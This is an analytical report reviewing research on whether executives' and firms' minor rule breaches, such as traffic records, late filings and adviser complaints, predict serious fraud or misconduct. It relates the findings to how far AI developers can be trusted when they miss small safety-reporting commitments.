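# Does Minor Executive and Corporate Misconduct Predict Serious Violations? The Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Developers

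## What does it mean for minor misconduct to predict serious misconduct?

Researchers in accounting, finance and criminology have long asked whether small breaches of the rules by executives or their companies predict large ones. The small breaches they study include speeding tickets, regulatory fines and modest overstatements of profit, and the large ones include accounting fraud, fatal accidents and repeat crime. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary businesses such as manufacturers, mines and brokerages. The question is now relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because outsiders can only partly check their safety promises and critics accuse some of them of failing to keep small promises.

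Suppose a developer releases a new model and publishes its safety report three weeks late. The report contains nothing alarming. The developer also has a safety framework, a published policy on what it will test and what safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The framework sets a safety threshold, a level of capability at which the developer must take a burdensome step, such as adding stronger protections or delaying a release. Does missing a deadline that would have been easy to meet suggest that the developer is less likely to take that step when a model reaches the threshold?

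This example resembles real events. Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without a key safety report, and critics called this a breach of its public commitments, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google said any suggestion that it had reneged was "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Those commitments were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since the start of 2026, now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on each one before or when they deploy it, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The largest developers must also follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of failing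 to follow its framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this law as one under which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Much of what outsiders see under such an arrangement is minor, such as a missed deadline or an omitted section.

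### Three claims that people run together

Minor misconduct predicts serious misconduct in the weakest sense if parties with a minor breach on record later commit serious violations more often than parties without one, whatever the reason. Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, compare this to car insurance. An insurer asks about accidents in the past three years and sets the premium accordingly, without having to believe that the last crash will cause the next one.

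The causal claim is stronger than the predictive one. It is that committing a small breach makes a large one more likely. If so, a company that filed late would have had a lower risk of later fraud if it had filed on time. The prevention claim is that if regulators stop or punish small breaches, fewer large ones will follow.

In *Remarks at the Securities Enforcement Forum* (2013), Mary Jo White explained why the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator she then chaired, would pursue small offences. She borrowed the "broken windows" theory of policing, in which an unrepaired window is a sign that nobody cares and that breaking more will have no consequences. She argued that in securities markets too, "minor violations that are overlooked or ignored can feed bigger ones". In a passage that JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes, she said the smallest infractions are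 very often "just the first step toward bigger ones". Both statements are causal, and she used them to justify a policy of prevention.

The SEC acted on the policy in September 2014, when it charged 34 people and companies with failing to file timely disclosures about their dealings in company stock. Nearly all of them settled for fines of up to $150,000, as Marketplace's *Why the SEC is all about ‘broken windows’* (2014) reported. These late filings are about the closest parallel in securities law to a late safety report. Mike Piwowar, one of White's fellow commissioners, thought the approach was a mistake. "If every rule is a priority, then no rule is a priority," he said in a speech covered by Reuters' *SEC's Piwowar takes a swing at broken windows enforcement policy*. His objection is that a regulator has limited attention. He could be right about that even if small breaches lead to big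 ones, and he doesn't address whether they predict them.

Minor misconduct can also predict serious misconduct without causing it. Carelessness might lead a chief executive both to file late and to let false figures into the accounts. Her late filings would then predict the false figures, but forcing her to file on time would not make her less careless. A crackdown on late filing might still reduce fraud, even if late filing never causes fraud, because it reminds everyone that the regulator is watching.

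Someone deciding how far to trust an AI developer needs to know only whether minor misconduct predicts serious misconduct. A regulator deciding whether to have its staff pursue late reports needs to know whether stopping minor misconduct prevents serious misconduct. This is harder to establish, because nobody can randomly assign companies to commit small offences and then see which ones commit fraud.

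### What counts as minor, and what counts as serious

In this report, minor misconduct means a breach that causes little direct harm or carries a light penalty, such as a speeding conviction, a small fine or a required report filed late. A serious violation is a breach that causes great harm or carries a heavy sanction, such as accounting fraud, a fatal safety failure or a corporate crime. A lapse is any failure to do what a rule or published commitment required, whatever the motive. The term is useful when nobody outside the company knows whether the failure was deliberate. Recidivism means offending again after an earlier recorded offence.

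The research uses looser definitions than these. Kedia and colleagues built their measure of a company's past record from federal enforcement data: product recalls, warning letters, antitrust investigations, labour violations and toxic emissions. They ranked each company against others in its industry and, as they acknowledge, did not account for severity. Their labour count combines violations connected with deaths and violations over unpaid overtime. The Environmental Protection Agency does not clearly define what level of emissions is a violation, so they used emissions relative to sales, which means a company could score badly without having broken any rule.

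Studies of individuals have a similar problem. *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012) uses executives' legal records, which range from speeding tickets to domestic violence, and few people would call domestic violence minor. In this literature, "minor" often means little more than "something other than the fraud under study".

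Much of the evidence on serious misconduct comes from accounting, and three terms recur. A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts, whether the error was deliberate or an honest mistake. An SEC enforcement release (Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release) is the regulator's public account of an accounting case, and researchers usually treat it as a better sign of fraud than a restatement. Earnings management means using accounting choices to make profits look better, whether or not the rules allow it. For example, a company might assume that more of its customers will pay their debts this year than last, which immediately raises reported profit and may be legal.

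Researchers also have to choose what kind of event to count. A fine requires a regulator to look, find something and decide to penalise it. A conviction also requires a prosecutor and proof, and *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 long-run studies, notes that companies rarely face criminal sanctions. A company with no convictions may therefore have a long list of regulatory offences. Counting accidents measures harm directly, and serious accidents are hard to hide, but luck plays a large part, so a carelessly run plant can operate for years without one.

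Some records are only allegations. Kedia and colleagues counted antitrust investigations, and they included shareholder lawsuits among their signs of misreporting regardless of how the cases ended. Kluin and colleagues say that a case brought by an authority is like an arrest and a concluded case is like a conviction. Of the 27 studies in their review that followed the same companies over time, sixteen combined criminal, civil and regulatory records, five used only criminal records and three used only regulatory ones. Two studies that both report repeat offending can therefore be measuring quite different things. For an AI developer, a late report, a fine for a late report and an accident involving a poorly tested model would likewise be separate kinds of evidence, and an observer who added them into one score would need to justify doing so.

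### How researchers measure the link

The base rate is the share of the whole group that commits the serious violation in a given period. In Kedia and colleagues' data, the SEC later took enforcement action over 0.8% of company-years (a company-year is one company observed for one year). About fifteen times as many company-years, 12%, led to a restatement.

Relative risk is the probability of an event in one group divided by its probability in another, so it doesn't show how common the event is. Kedia and colleagues report that a worse compliance record goes with a 25% higher likelihood of SEC enforcement. They compare a company with an average record to one whose record is worse by one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread), with everything else at its average. The estimated probability rises from 0.44% to 0.55%, which is a relative risk of 1.25 and roughly one extra case in every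 900 company-years. For restatements, the same change in the record moves the probability from 12% to 13.1%. The relative risk is only about 1.09, but there are ten times as many extra cases because restatements are much more common than SEC enforcement.

Studies that follow people or companies until an event happens usually report a hazard ratio. This is one group's chance of having the event in the next period divided by another group's, counting only those who have not yet had it. The ratio between the shares of each group that have had the event after a longer period can be smaller. Suppose that each year, among factories that have not yet had a serious accident, 20% of those with a past fine have one, against 10% of those without. The hazard ratio is 2. After ten years, 89% of the fined factories and 65% of the others will have had an accident, so the fined group's share is only about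 1.4 times as high.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is among later offenders than among non-offenders. If 40% of companies that go on to commit fraud had an earlier fine, compared with 10% of companies that do not, the likelihood ratio of a fine is 4. Turning this into a forecast requires the base rate. If ten companies in a thousand will commit fraud, four of those ten have a fine, and so do 99 of the other 990. Four of the 103 companies with a fine will therefore commit fraud. A fine raises a company's chance of committing fraud from 1% to about 4%, so a company with a fine very probably will not commit fraud.

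Serious violations are rare, so researchers often start with known offenders and build a matched sample by adding non-offenders that are similar in other respects, such as size or industry. Davidson and colleagues compared 109 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 109 that had not. Half of their sample had committed fraud, compared with closer to one in a hundred public companies, and they warn that their design limits what anyone can infer about the size of the effect in the general population.

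Fixed effects are a statistical control that compares cases only within the same unit, such as a firm, industry, place, year or person. Suppose mining companies average ten safety fines each and 4% of them misreport their accounts, while software companies average one fine and 1% misreport. Across the two industries together, fines predict misreporting. But if a mining company with fifteen fines is no more likely to misreport than one with five, and the same pattern holds in software, the link comes entirely from the difference between the industries, and industry fixed effects will remove it. Fixed effects also remove everything else that stays constant within the unit, so a study with fixed effects for each person cannot detect a lifelong disposition to break rules, even if that disposition explains the link.

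### What might produce the link

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why minor misconduct might predict serious misconduct. A stable personal trait may cause both; Davidson and colleagues interpret an executive's legal record as a symptom of low self-control and disregard for the law. A permissive organisation may produce all kinds of breaches because its staff learn that finishing the job matters more than how they do it. Misconduct may escalate, as when a chief executive overstates profit a little one year and needs a larger overstatement the next year to keep up. It may also spread as newcomers pick up their colleagues' habits.

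More than one of these explanations could be true, but their implications differ. If the trait explanation is right, risk should follow an executive to her next job, whereas if the organisation is to blame, the risk should remain after she leaves. In both cases the small breach is only a sign of the underlying problem, so preventing it would do little to prevent the large one. The small breach helps cause the large one only under the escalation and spread explanations, so White's argument that minor violations feed bigger ones depends on one of them being true.

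All four explanations assume that a record reflects conduct. But only caught offences enter the record, and authorities watch some parties more closely than others, so a record may reflect scrutiny instead. This distortion is called detection bias. Kluin and colleagues describe how inspectors who find a serious violation return to check whether the company has fixed it, and may find others. Those further violations are recorded partly because of the first.

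Two factories could break the same rules equally often while inspectors visit one every year and the other every five years. Over two decades, the first would collect about five times as many citations, in both the early and the later years. A researcher who compared them would find that early citations predict later ones, even though the factories behaved identically. Fraud data have the same weakness, because Davidson and colleagues could include only fraud that the SEC had detected and pursued. Likewise, an AI developer whose releases draw the most outside scrutiny could end up with the longest list of late reports.

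## Are executives with legal records more likely to commit fraud?

A chief executive's speeding conviction has no direct connection with the company's accounts. It depends mostly on the chief executive, while a late company report can depend on the company's staff, its industry and how closely a regulator is watching. If speeding convictions are still associated with accounting fraud, something about the person is a likely reason. Davidson and colleagues built their study on this idea, using licensed private investigators to search the legal records of executives at companies with and without a known fraud.

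A 2007 study of parking tickets helped inspire the research on executives' legal records. The economists Ray Fisman and Edward Miguel found that the United Nations officials with the most parking tickets in New York tended to come from the most corrupt countries. As Dey recalls in *When Hiring CEOs, Focus on Character* (2022), she and her colleagues wondered whether executives who end up in scandals also ignore minor traffic laws. The analogy is loose, because a diplomat's parking tickets may reflect what is normal in his country more than his own character. But there was also a gap in fraud research. US auditing standards list three conditions for fraud: pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets the person justify it. Researchers had mostly studied the first two, and a legal record looked like a way to measure the third.

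### Fraud companies and their matches

Davidson and colleagues started with 3,148 SEC enforcement releases and dropped those that did not concern accounting fraud. They then excluded most of the remaining companies because share-price, accounting or pay data were missing. That left 109 companies whose frauds began between 1992 and 2004, about 70% of them between 1997 and 2001. They matched each one with a control company in the same broad industry group that had the closest predicted risk of fraud, based on factors such as size, debt, share-price swings and the CEO's age. An executive had a "record" if the investigators found any conviction, including for traffic offences, from before the year the fraud began.

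Of the 109 CEOs at fraud companies, 22 (20%) had a legal record, compared with 5 of the 109 (5%) at control companies. Of the 27 CEOs with records, 22 ran fraud companies, compared with 87 of the 191 without records. These last two proportions don't measure the real-world risk of fraud, because fraud companies made up half the sample.

The main analysis follows each CEO year by year in office, for a total of 1,703 company-years, and adjusts for the company's valuation, its profitability and the rate of fraud in its industry. The hazard ratio for fraud is 2.21, so a company whose CEO had a record was about 120% more likely to begin a fraud in the next year. The ratio for the SEC identifying the CEO personally as a perpetrator is 7.47. Davidson and colleagues then added controls one at a time for press coverage, the CEO's wealth, the CEO's perks, and a score based on accounting warning signs.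 The ratio for fraud stayed between 1.98 and 2.59, and the ratio for the CEO being named stayed between 6.2 and 8.8.

These figures come from the 2012 working paper. Davidson and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the 2015 *Journal of Financial Economics* version, and Dey's 2022 account still gives "more than twice" for fraud and "seven times" for being named. Both ratios are less exact than they look because they rest on 27 people with records.

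### Comparing the CEO with the CFO

Companies that hire a CEO with a drug conviction may be riskier in ways that matching on size and debt would miss. Davidson and colleagues' best answer to this objection is a test that compares executives within the same company. They randomly chose 75 of the 109 companies where fraud occurred and obtained records for both the CEO and the chief financial officer (CFO). Both executives worked at the company at the time of the fraud, and the same investigation covered them, so if the SEC more often names the one with a record, differences between companies cannot be the reason.

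The SEC named 48 of the 75 CEOs and 37 of the 75 CFOs. Among all the CEOs in this group 24% had a record, and among the named ones 31% did. Those percentages work out to 15 of the 18 CEOs with records being named, compared with 33 of the 57 without. For CFOs it is about 8 of 13 against 29 of 62. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a record made an executive 42% more likely to be named, or 25% more likely once they exclude companies where the SEC named neither. (The paper's counts don't quite reconcile. It has the SEC naming both executives at 30 companies and neither at 14, which together with the totals above accounts for only 69 companies.)

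The effect was bound to be smaller than 647%, because the SEC named most of the CEOs in this group anyway. It is still the paper's most convincing evidence that a record reflects something about the individual. Every company in the test had committed fraud, so the result can't show whether fraud is more likely when the CEO has a record. The test also relies on the SEC's judgement about who was responsible, and investigators might be more willing to name a CEO who already has a drug conviction.

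Davidson and colleagues have one result that does not depend on the SEC. They counted how often each company's quarterly profit exactly met analysts' forecasts or beat them by one cent, which researchers treat as a sign of earnings management. Over the previous eight quarters, the share of quarters in which this happened was about 5.6 percentage points higher at companies whose CEO had a legal record. This is suggestive, but many honest companies also meet or just beat forecasts, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call such measures controversial.

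### What a record did not predict

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a CEO's record reveals the CEO's own propensity to misreport, not a permissive company culture. In a permissive culture, other people at the company should also have committed more fraud, and the accounts should have contained more honest mistakes. But a CEO's record had no significant relation to whether the SEC named other insiders, and honest mistakes were no more common under CEOs with records. These CEOs also did not appoint more CFOs with records, and the risk of fraud did not grow the longer they stayed. The pattern within this study is fairly clear, though other researchers dispute how far misconduct follows the person in general.

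Davidson and colleagues compared 94 companies that had made unintentional material accounting errors with about 180 that had not. In the error group, 8% of CEOs had a legal record, against 7% in the other group, and all of these records were for traffic offences. They take the similar rates as a sign that a record predicts deliberate misreporting but not carelessness. However, the comparison shows only that traffic records did not predict accounting errors, and a drug or violence conviction might still have predicted them.

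Expensive possessions gave nearly the opposite pattern. Davidson and colleagues classed a CEO as "unfrugal" if he owned a car that cost more than $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet, or a home worth more than twice the typical price in the area. None of this is misconduct. Unfrugal CEOs were no more likely than frugal ones to be perpetrators themselves, but their companies had more trouble around them:

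| What Davidson and colleagues looked at | CEO with a legal record | CEO without luxury assets |
|---|---|---|
| SEC names the CEO for fraud | 647% higher hazard | No significant link |
| SEC names other insiders for fraud | No significant link | 94% lower hazard |
| Honest material errors in the accounts | No significant link | 41% lower hazard |
| Risk of fraud as the CEO's tenure lengthens | No significant change | Falls about 6% a year |

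Under unfrugal CEOs, by contrast, the risk of fraud rose by about 6% for each year in office. Over the same tenures, executives' pay became more sensitive to the share price and CEOs had more social ties to supposedly independent directors. In this sample, a CEO's owning a large boat was a better predictor of sloppy accounts than a speeding ticket. This is a reason to be cautious about treating every rule breach as a sign of poor controls, since the behavior that accompanies weak controls may not break any rules.

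### How minor were the offences?

The headline numbers combine all legal records, from a single speeding ticket to a drug felony. Of the 22 fraud-company CEOs with records, 12 had at least one serious offence (domestic violence, reckless behaviour, drunk driving or a drug charge). None of the five control CEOs with records did. Excluding the serious offenders leaves ten CEOs on the fraud side and five on the control side, all with nothing worse than traffic offences. Davidson and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it is the one that bears on minor misconduct.

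The ten-to-five split among CEOs with traffic records is weak evidence of a link. If those fifteen CEOs had been assigned to the two groups by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The twelve-to-nothing split among CEOs with serious offences would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 tries, so most of the study's statistical strength comes from them. The counts for traffic offences alone are compatible with either no link or a strong one.

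Davidson and colleagues say in a footnote that their results hold when they consider only whether an executive has speeding tickets. This is some reassurance, but a CEO with a speeding ticket and a drug conviction still counts as a speeder in that test, so it cannot separate people who only speed from people who also do worse. Davidson and colleagues report 22 traffic offences among fraud-company CEOs and 9 among the controls, but not how many of the 22 belong to the twelve serious offenders. Dey's later statement that even minor infractions were significantly more common at fraud companies has the same problem.

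The controls may also have been unusually law-abiding. Dey reports that in a search of more than 1,000 US executives, 18% of CEOs had infractions, ranging from minor traffic offences to sexual assault. That is about four times the rate in the control group and close to the 20% at the fraud companies. If 18% is normal, a group of 109 CEOs would include about 20 with a record, so finding 22 would be unremarkable. Similarly, about 20% of 2,201 chief executives and board members of listed Finnish companies had a criminal conviction, mostly for traffic offences such as drunk driving, according to the University of Oulu's *One in five executives of Finnish publicly traded companies has a criminal conviction* (2023).

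This comparison is rough. Davidson and colleagues counted only convictions before a particular year, while the larger search may have included earlier or later years, and Finnish court registers are a different source. Still, 8% of the CEOs of the 94 companies with honest errors had records, well below 20%. The gap is therefore probably not due only to which CEOs happened to be in the control group, but its exact size is unreliable.

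Dey advises boards that they needn't reject a candidate over a speeding ticket but should treat it as a warning sign, especially if the offence is recent or repeated. The study provides decent support for treating a drug or violence conviction as a warning sign, but very little for treating a single speeding ticket as one.

### Insider trading, where the offences can be separated

The same researchers later studied a much more common behaviour, executives trading their own company's shares. Such trades are often legal, but consistently good timing suggests the executive is using information other investors lack. Because several executives at one company trade the same stock, researchers can compare those with records directly with colleagues who have none.

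*Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance* (2019) reports that executives with records earned significantly higher profits on both purchases and sales, and that these profits rose with the severity of the offence. Blackout policies, which are company rules that ban insiders from trading during certain periods, reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences. The policies had no visible effect on executives with serious offences, who were more likely to trade during blackouts and to report their trades to the SEC after the deadline.

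*Executives' Legal Records and Insider Trading Activities* (2016), an earlier version of the work, found that stronger governance was associated with lower trading profits among record-holders in general. When the researchers later separated record-holders by the severity of their offenses, this pattern held for the traffic offenders. Grouping speeding tickets with violent crimes can hide such differences.

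This study also provides better evidence on minor offences, because it has a separate group of executives with only traffic offences. Those executives seem to take an advantage when the rules allow it and mostly stop when the rules don't. That is a milder trait than general contempt for the law, and unusually profitable trading is much less serious than accounting fraud. Late reporting, a minor breach at work, is also associated with serious offences outside work, so being busy does not explain all of it.

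### Backdated stock options

Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, looked for evidence of CEOs' character in how they handled their own pay. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the grant date. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some executives secretly backdated their options by choosing an earlier grant date on which the price had been low, which made the options more valuable at the shareholders' expense.

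Biggerstaff and colleagues could not observe most backdating directly, so they looked for CEOs whose option grants were dated at favorable times suspiciously often. They found 249 between 1992 and 2009, about five times as many as chance would produce. That implies that around 50 were merely lucky, and counting them as suspects would tend to make any true link look weaker than it is.

The companies these CEOs ran committed fraud at a rate of 8.82%, compared with 2.94% for companies of similar size in the same industries. The CEOs' companies were also 14.55% more likely to narrowly meet or beat analysts' forecasts. When a suspect CEO arrived at a new company, earnings management and acquisitions increased there, mostly when the CEO was hired from outside. That last result matters for the dispute over whether to blame the person or the organisation, but it concerns earnings management, not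 proven fraud.

Backdating is hard to call minor. The sums were small compared with Enron's, but an executive who secretly changes a date to make his options worth more has falsified something for money. The SEC brought accounting cases over backdating, and Davidson and colleagues excluded 24 of them from the enforcement releases they studied. Biggerstaff and colleagues have therefore shown that one form of financial dishonesty goes with another. This link is stronger and less surprising than the one between speeding and fraud, but more than nine in ten of the suspect CEOs' companies had no recorded fraud.

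### Scandals and infidelity

Other researchers have studied private behaviour that became public. *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Walkling, 2017) summarises a study by Walkling, Brandon Cline and Adam Yore of 219 allegations of dishonesty, substance abuse, sexual misadventure and violence against executives. One CEO allegedly lied about having a computer science degree, and a division head allegedly assaulted his girlfriend. Shareholders lost 1.6% on average when the news broke, and 4.1% when the accused was the CEO. The companies were also significantly more likely to manipulate earnings, and more likely to face shareholder lawsuits or federal fraud charges over matters unrelated to the allegations.

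Many of these allegations are not minor. They also reached the press, which makes the later lawsuits hard to interpret. Lawyers and investigators are more likely to target a company when its share price has just dropped and its CEO is in the news, even if its accounts are no worse than other companies'. This problem affects the evidence on earnings manipulation less.

Auditors, who have money at stake, treat such allegations as informative. They respond by raising their fees and sometimes by resigning, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal*. They react more to dishonesty and sexual misconduct than to substance abuse or violence. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, got their strongest results from CEOs with drug, driving and violence offences. Either auditors give too little weight to substance abuse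 and violence, or conviction records and newspaper allegations identify different sorts of people.

Boards also react strongly to personal misconduct. Walkling reports that the probability of a CEO leaving rose by 41% after an indiscretion. The University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal* describes research led by Aaron Hill, which found that companies were five times more likely to fire a CEO for personal misconduct than for overseeing financial fraud. Hill's explanation is that a CEO can deny responsibility for a fraud but cannot deny an affair. The severity of a board's response therefore doesn't measure how well private conduct predicts fraud.

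*Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2017) avoids the problem of who gets caught, at least for private misconduct. It uses customer data that hackers released in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. The leak covered 36 million accounts, according to UT News' *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*. Because the hack exposed all the customers at once, their presence in the data cannot be a result of somebody already suspecting them of something else.

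Griffin and colleagues matched the site's accounts to police officers, financial advisers, defendants in SEC white-collar cases, and corporate CEOs and CFOs. Advisers with misconduct records and the SEC defendants were twice as likely as comparison groups to have used the site, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Companies whose CEO or CFO had used it were more than twice as likely to engage in two forms of corporate misconduct. Differences in region, company, executive background and culture did not explain the link.

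I find this the hardest of the private-conduct results to explain away, although regulators still had to detect the misconduct at work. But it is not really evidence about minor offences, because infidelity usually breaks no law and involves sustained deception of someone close, which is arguably more like fraud than minor speeding is.

### Risk-taking, or disregard for rules?

A legal record might reveal a taste for risk rather than contempt for rules. Amir, Kallunki and Nilsson (2014), in *Criminal convictions and risk taking*, found that Swedish listed companies with more convicted or suspected directors and CEOs had more volatile earnings and wrote off more of the value of failed acquisitions. Both are signs of risky management rather than violations.

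Davidson and colleagues tried to rule out a taste for risk as the explanation. They measured risk-seeking by whether the CEO owned a motorcycle and by how much the company spent on research, investment and acquisitions. They measured overconfidence by whether the CEO kept buying the company's stock, and narcissism by the size of his signature. None of these measures was associated with having a record, and the link between records and fraud remained after controlling for them. The measures are crude, and the ones for overconfidence and narcissism covered only 76 and 70 companies, but a taste for risk does not seem to fully explain the link.

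Nobody seems to have repeated the American fraud study on a new sample. The closest recent work is a far larger Finnish study, *Family Matters* (Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues, 2026), which used court records to test whether executives commit financial offences more often if their parents did. The data cover about 76,000 executives from 1995 to 2019, and around three in 1,000 were prosecuted for a financial offence in a given year, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Does financial wrongdoing run in the family?*. Executives whose parent had such a history were 153% more likely to be prosecuted themselves. The link held after the researchers controlled for the executive's own earlier offences, education, income and employer, but they do not claim it is causal.

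Parents and children tended to commit the same category of financial crime. Wayne Landsman, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign that children learn particular habits rather than a general tendency to break rules. If he is right, that counts against the idea that traffic convictions and false accounts come from the same general disregard for the law. The evidence isn't conclusive, because parents could pass on specific habits even if people also differ in how law-abiding they are overall. But it does suggest that the best warning of financial misconduct is an earlier offence of the same kind, in the same line of work.

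## Do financial advisers with misconduct records reoffend?

The main study of executives' private offences included only 27 people with legal records. Records on financial advisers in the United States allow a far larger test, in which the earlier and later offences both happen at work. With few exceptions, anyone who trades securities for customers in the US must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Registered advisers must disclose customer complaints, regulatory actions, criminal proceedings, bankruptcies and dismissals. FINRA publishes much of this on its free BrokerCheck website, along with each person's employment history.

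Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used this register to follow all 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015. They use "adviser" for everyone registered with FINRA, including stockbrokers. Because the register covers the whole profession, they could measure the base rate of misconduct directly, without a matched sample, and see where offenders went when they changed jobs.

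FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, and Egan and colleagues counted six of them as misconduct: customer disputes that ended in a settlement, customer disputes that ended in an award, final regulatory actions, final criminal cases, final civil cases, and departures from a firm after allegations. They left out personal bankruptcies, pending complaints, and complaints that the firm denied or the customer withdrew. By this measure, 0.60% of advisers commit misconduct in a given year, and about 7% have a record of it. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024), an update by the same researchers, reports almost the same share, about one adviser in fifteen.

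Few of these offences are minor. The most common allegations are that the adviser sold unsuitable investments, misrepresented them, or traded without permission. The median settlement is $40,000, more than half the net worth of the median American household in 2011.

### How many offend again

The abstract of Egan and colleagues' study describes roughly a third of advisers with misconduct records as repeat offenders, though the body of the working paper gives 27%. They calculate that only about 2% of offenders would have a second offence if misconduct occurred at random among advisers.

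That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The 2% covers 3.6 years, the average time offenders are observed after a first offence, while the 27% counts disclosures over a whole career. If offences were random, with a risk of 0.6% a year, about 11% of offenders would have a second offence within twenty years. One episode could also produce several disclosures if several customers complained about the same bad product. Even so, 27% is too high for bad luck to be a good explanation.

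The timing of later offences helps to separate new misconduct from the aftermath of old misconduct. Among advisers with a new offence on record, 11% have another in the following year, about 4% have one in the fifth year, and 1.5% have one in the ninth. Some of the first-year figure probably comes from related complaints that arrive late. Late complaints are a much less plausible explanation for the ninth-year figure, which is still two and a half times the average. The decline is harder to interpret because the later figures include only advisers still in the industry, and the worst offenders may have left.

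### Comparing advisers in the same office

Advisers with records might reoffend only because they work at bad firms or serve clients who are easy to cheat. Egan and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts whether an adviser commits misconduct in a given year:

*new misconduct = constant + β × earlier record + adviser characteristics + firm-county-year effect + error*

The earlier record variable is 1 if the adviser has a record and 0 if not, so β is the extra annual risk associated with a record, in percentage points. The adviser characteristics are experience and professional exams. The last term before the error is a fixed effect with a separate value for every combination of firm, county and year, so the regression compares a Morgan Stanley adviser in Palm Beach in 2010 only with other Morgan Stanley advisers there that year. They share an employer and a local regulator,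 and are living through the same financial crisis.

Without controls, β is 2.40 percentage points. Adding that to the average risk of 0.60% gives 3%, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that prior offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. With the firm-county-year effects, β falls to 1.90 points, which puts offenders' risk closer to four times the average. The paper's introduction is slightly wrong to attach the fivefold figure to this stricter comparison. About a fifth of the raw gap comes from where and when offenders work and from their experience and exams. The rest remains when offenders are compared with their colleagues.

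The absolute risk is still low. The 0.60% average includes advisers with records, and working back from it gives an annual risk of about 2.8% for them and 0.4% for advisers without records. In any one year, about 97 out of 100 advisers with a record have no new misconduct entered in the register. Advisers with clean records are so much more numerous that they commit about two-thirds of each year's new misconduct. A customer who avoided everyone with a record would be considerably safer, but most of the risk to customers as a whole would remain.

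The number of clients an adviser deals with could still explain part of the gap. An adviser with 300 clients has more chances to offend, and more people who might complain, than a colleague in the same office with none. When Egan and colleagues reran the regression on advisers in client-facing jobs, β fell to about 1.4 points. It was also about 1.4 when they controlled for the money each adviser managed and the revenue he brought in. The base rate among client-facing advisers is presumably above 0.60%, so the relative risk would have fallen proportionally more than β. These checks cover only people still working in the industry, so some of the drop may come from excluding offenders who had already left.

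### Severe misconduct follows severe misconduct

The link also holds under narrower definitions of misconduct. Egan and colleagues used two measures of severe misconduct, meant to capture clear dishonesty. The broader one includes fraud, forgery, unauthorised trading, churning (trading a client's account excessively to earn commissions), selling unregistered securities, and misrepresenting or omitting key facts. The narrower one excludes settled disputes about misrepresentation and omission.

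| Definition used for both past and new misconduct | Average annual risk | Extra annual risk with a record | Approximate multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six categories | 0.60% | 1.90 points | 4 |
| Severe, broader measure | 0.24% | 1.53 points | 7 |
| Severe, narrower measure | 0.13% | 1.15 points | 10 |

Under narrower definitions of misconduct, advisers with records have a higher relative risk of reoffending but a lower absolute risk. An adviser with a record of the narrowest kind has a roughly 1.3% chance each year of doing something similar again.

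However, in the table's severe rows, both the past and the new offence are severe, so the table shows serious offenders committing further serious offences. It does not show whether an adviser with one small settled complaint is more likely to commit fraud later. Egan and colleagues could have tested that by using only the less serious records to predict severe misconduct, but they don't report doing so. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because an offence outside the severe group isn't necessarily mild. As they point out, its description on the register may be too vague to classify.

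They do report, in a footnote, that repeat offenders who have already committed a particular type of offence are 8 to 19 percentage points more likely than other repeat offenders to commit that type. This fits the Finnish finding that parents and children tend to commit the same categories of financial crime.

The closest evidence on minor matters comes from a regression that separates disclosures by type, again comparing advisers within the same firm, county and year. It estimates the annual risk of new misconduct of any severity. A past settlement with a customer is associated with a risk 2.07 percentage points higher, a complaint that the firm denied with 1.34 points, and a withdrawn complaint with 2.40 points, though withdrawn complaints are rare and that estimate is less precise. An unpaid court judgment or lien is associated with a risk 1.19 points higher, and a personal bankruptcy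 or similar arrangement with creditors with only 0.23 points.

A criminal case is associated with a 0.57-point increase in the chance of misconduct towards customers, less than half the increase associated with an unsuccessful customer complaint. FINRA's criminal category includes acquittals and dismissed charges, which would weaken the association. Unsuccessful complaints may be more predictive because many of them are justified, or because some advisers have clients who complain a lot. The register data can't distinguish between these explanations.

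### Where offenders go

Of the advisers who commit misconduct, 48% leave their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. Firms seem to consider the size of the offence, since advisers whose misconduct led to larger settlements are more likely to leave. But 44% of those who leave after misconduct join another advisory firm within a year, close to the 52% of other leavers. So out of every 100 offenders, 52 stay at their firm, 21 move to another and 27 leave the industry. Among advisers without new misconduct, about 9 in 100 leave the industry each year.

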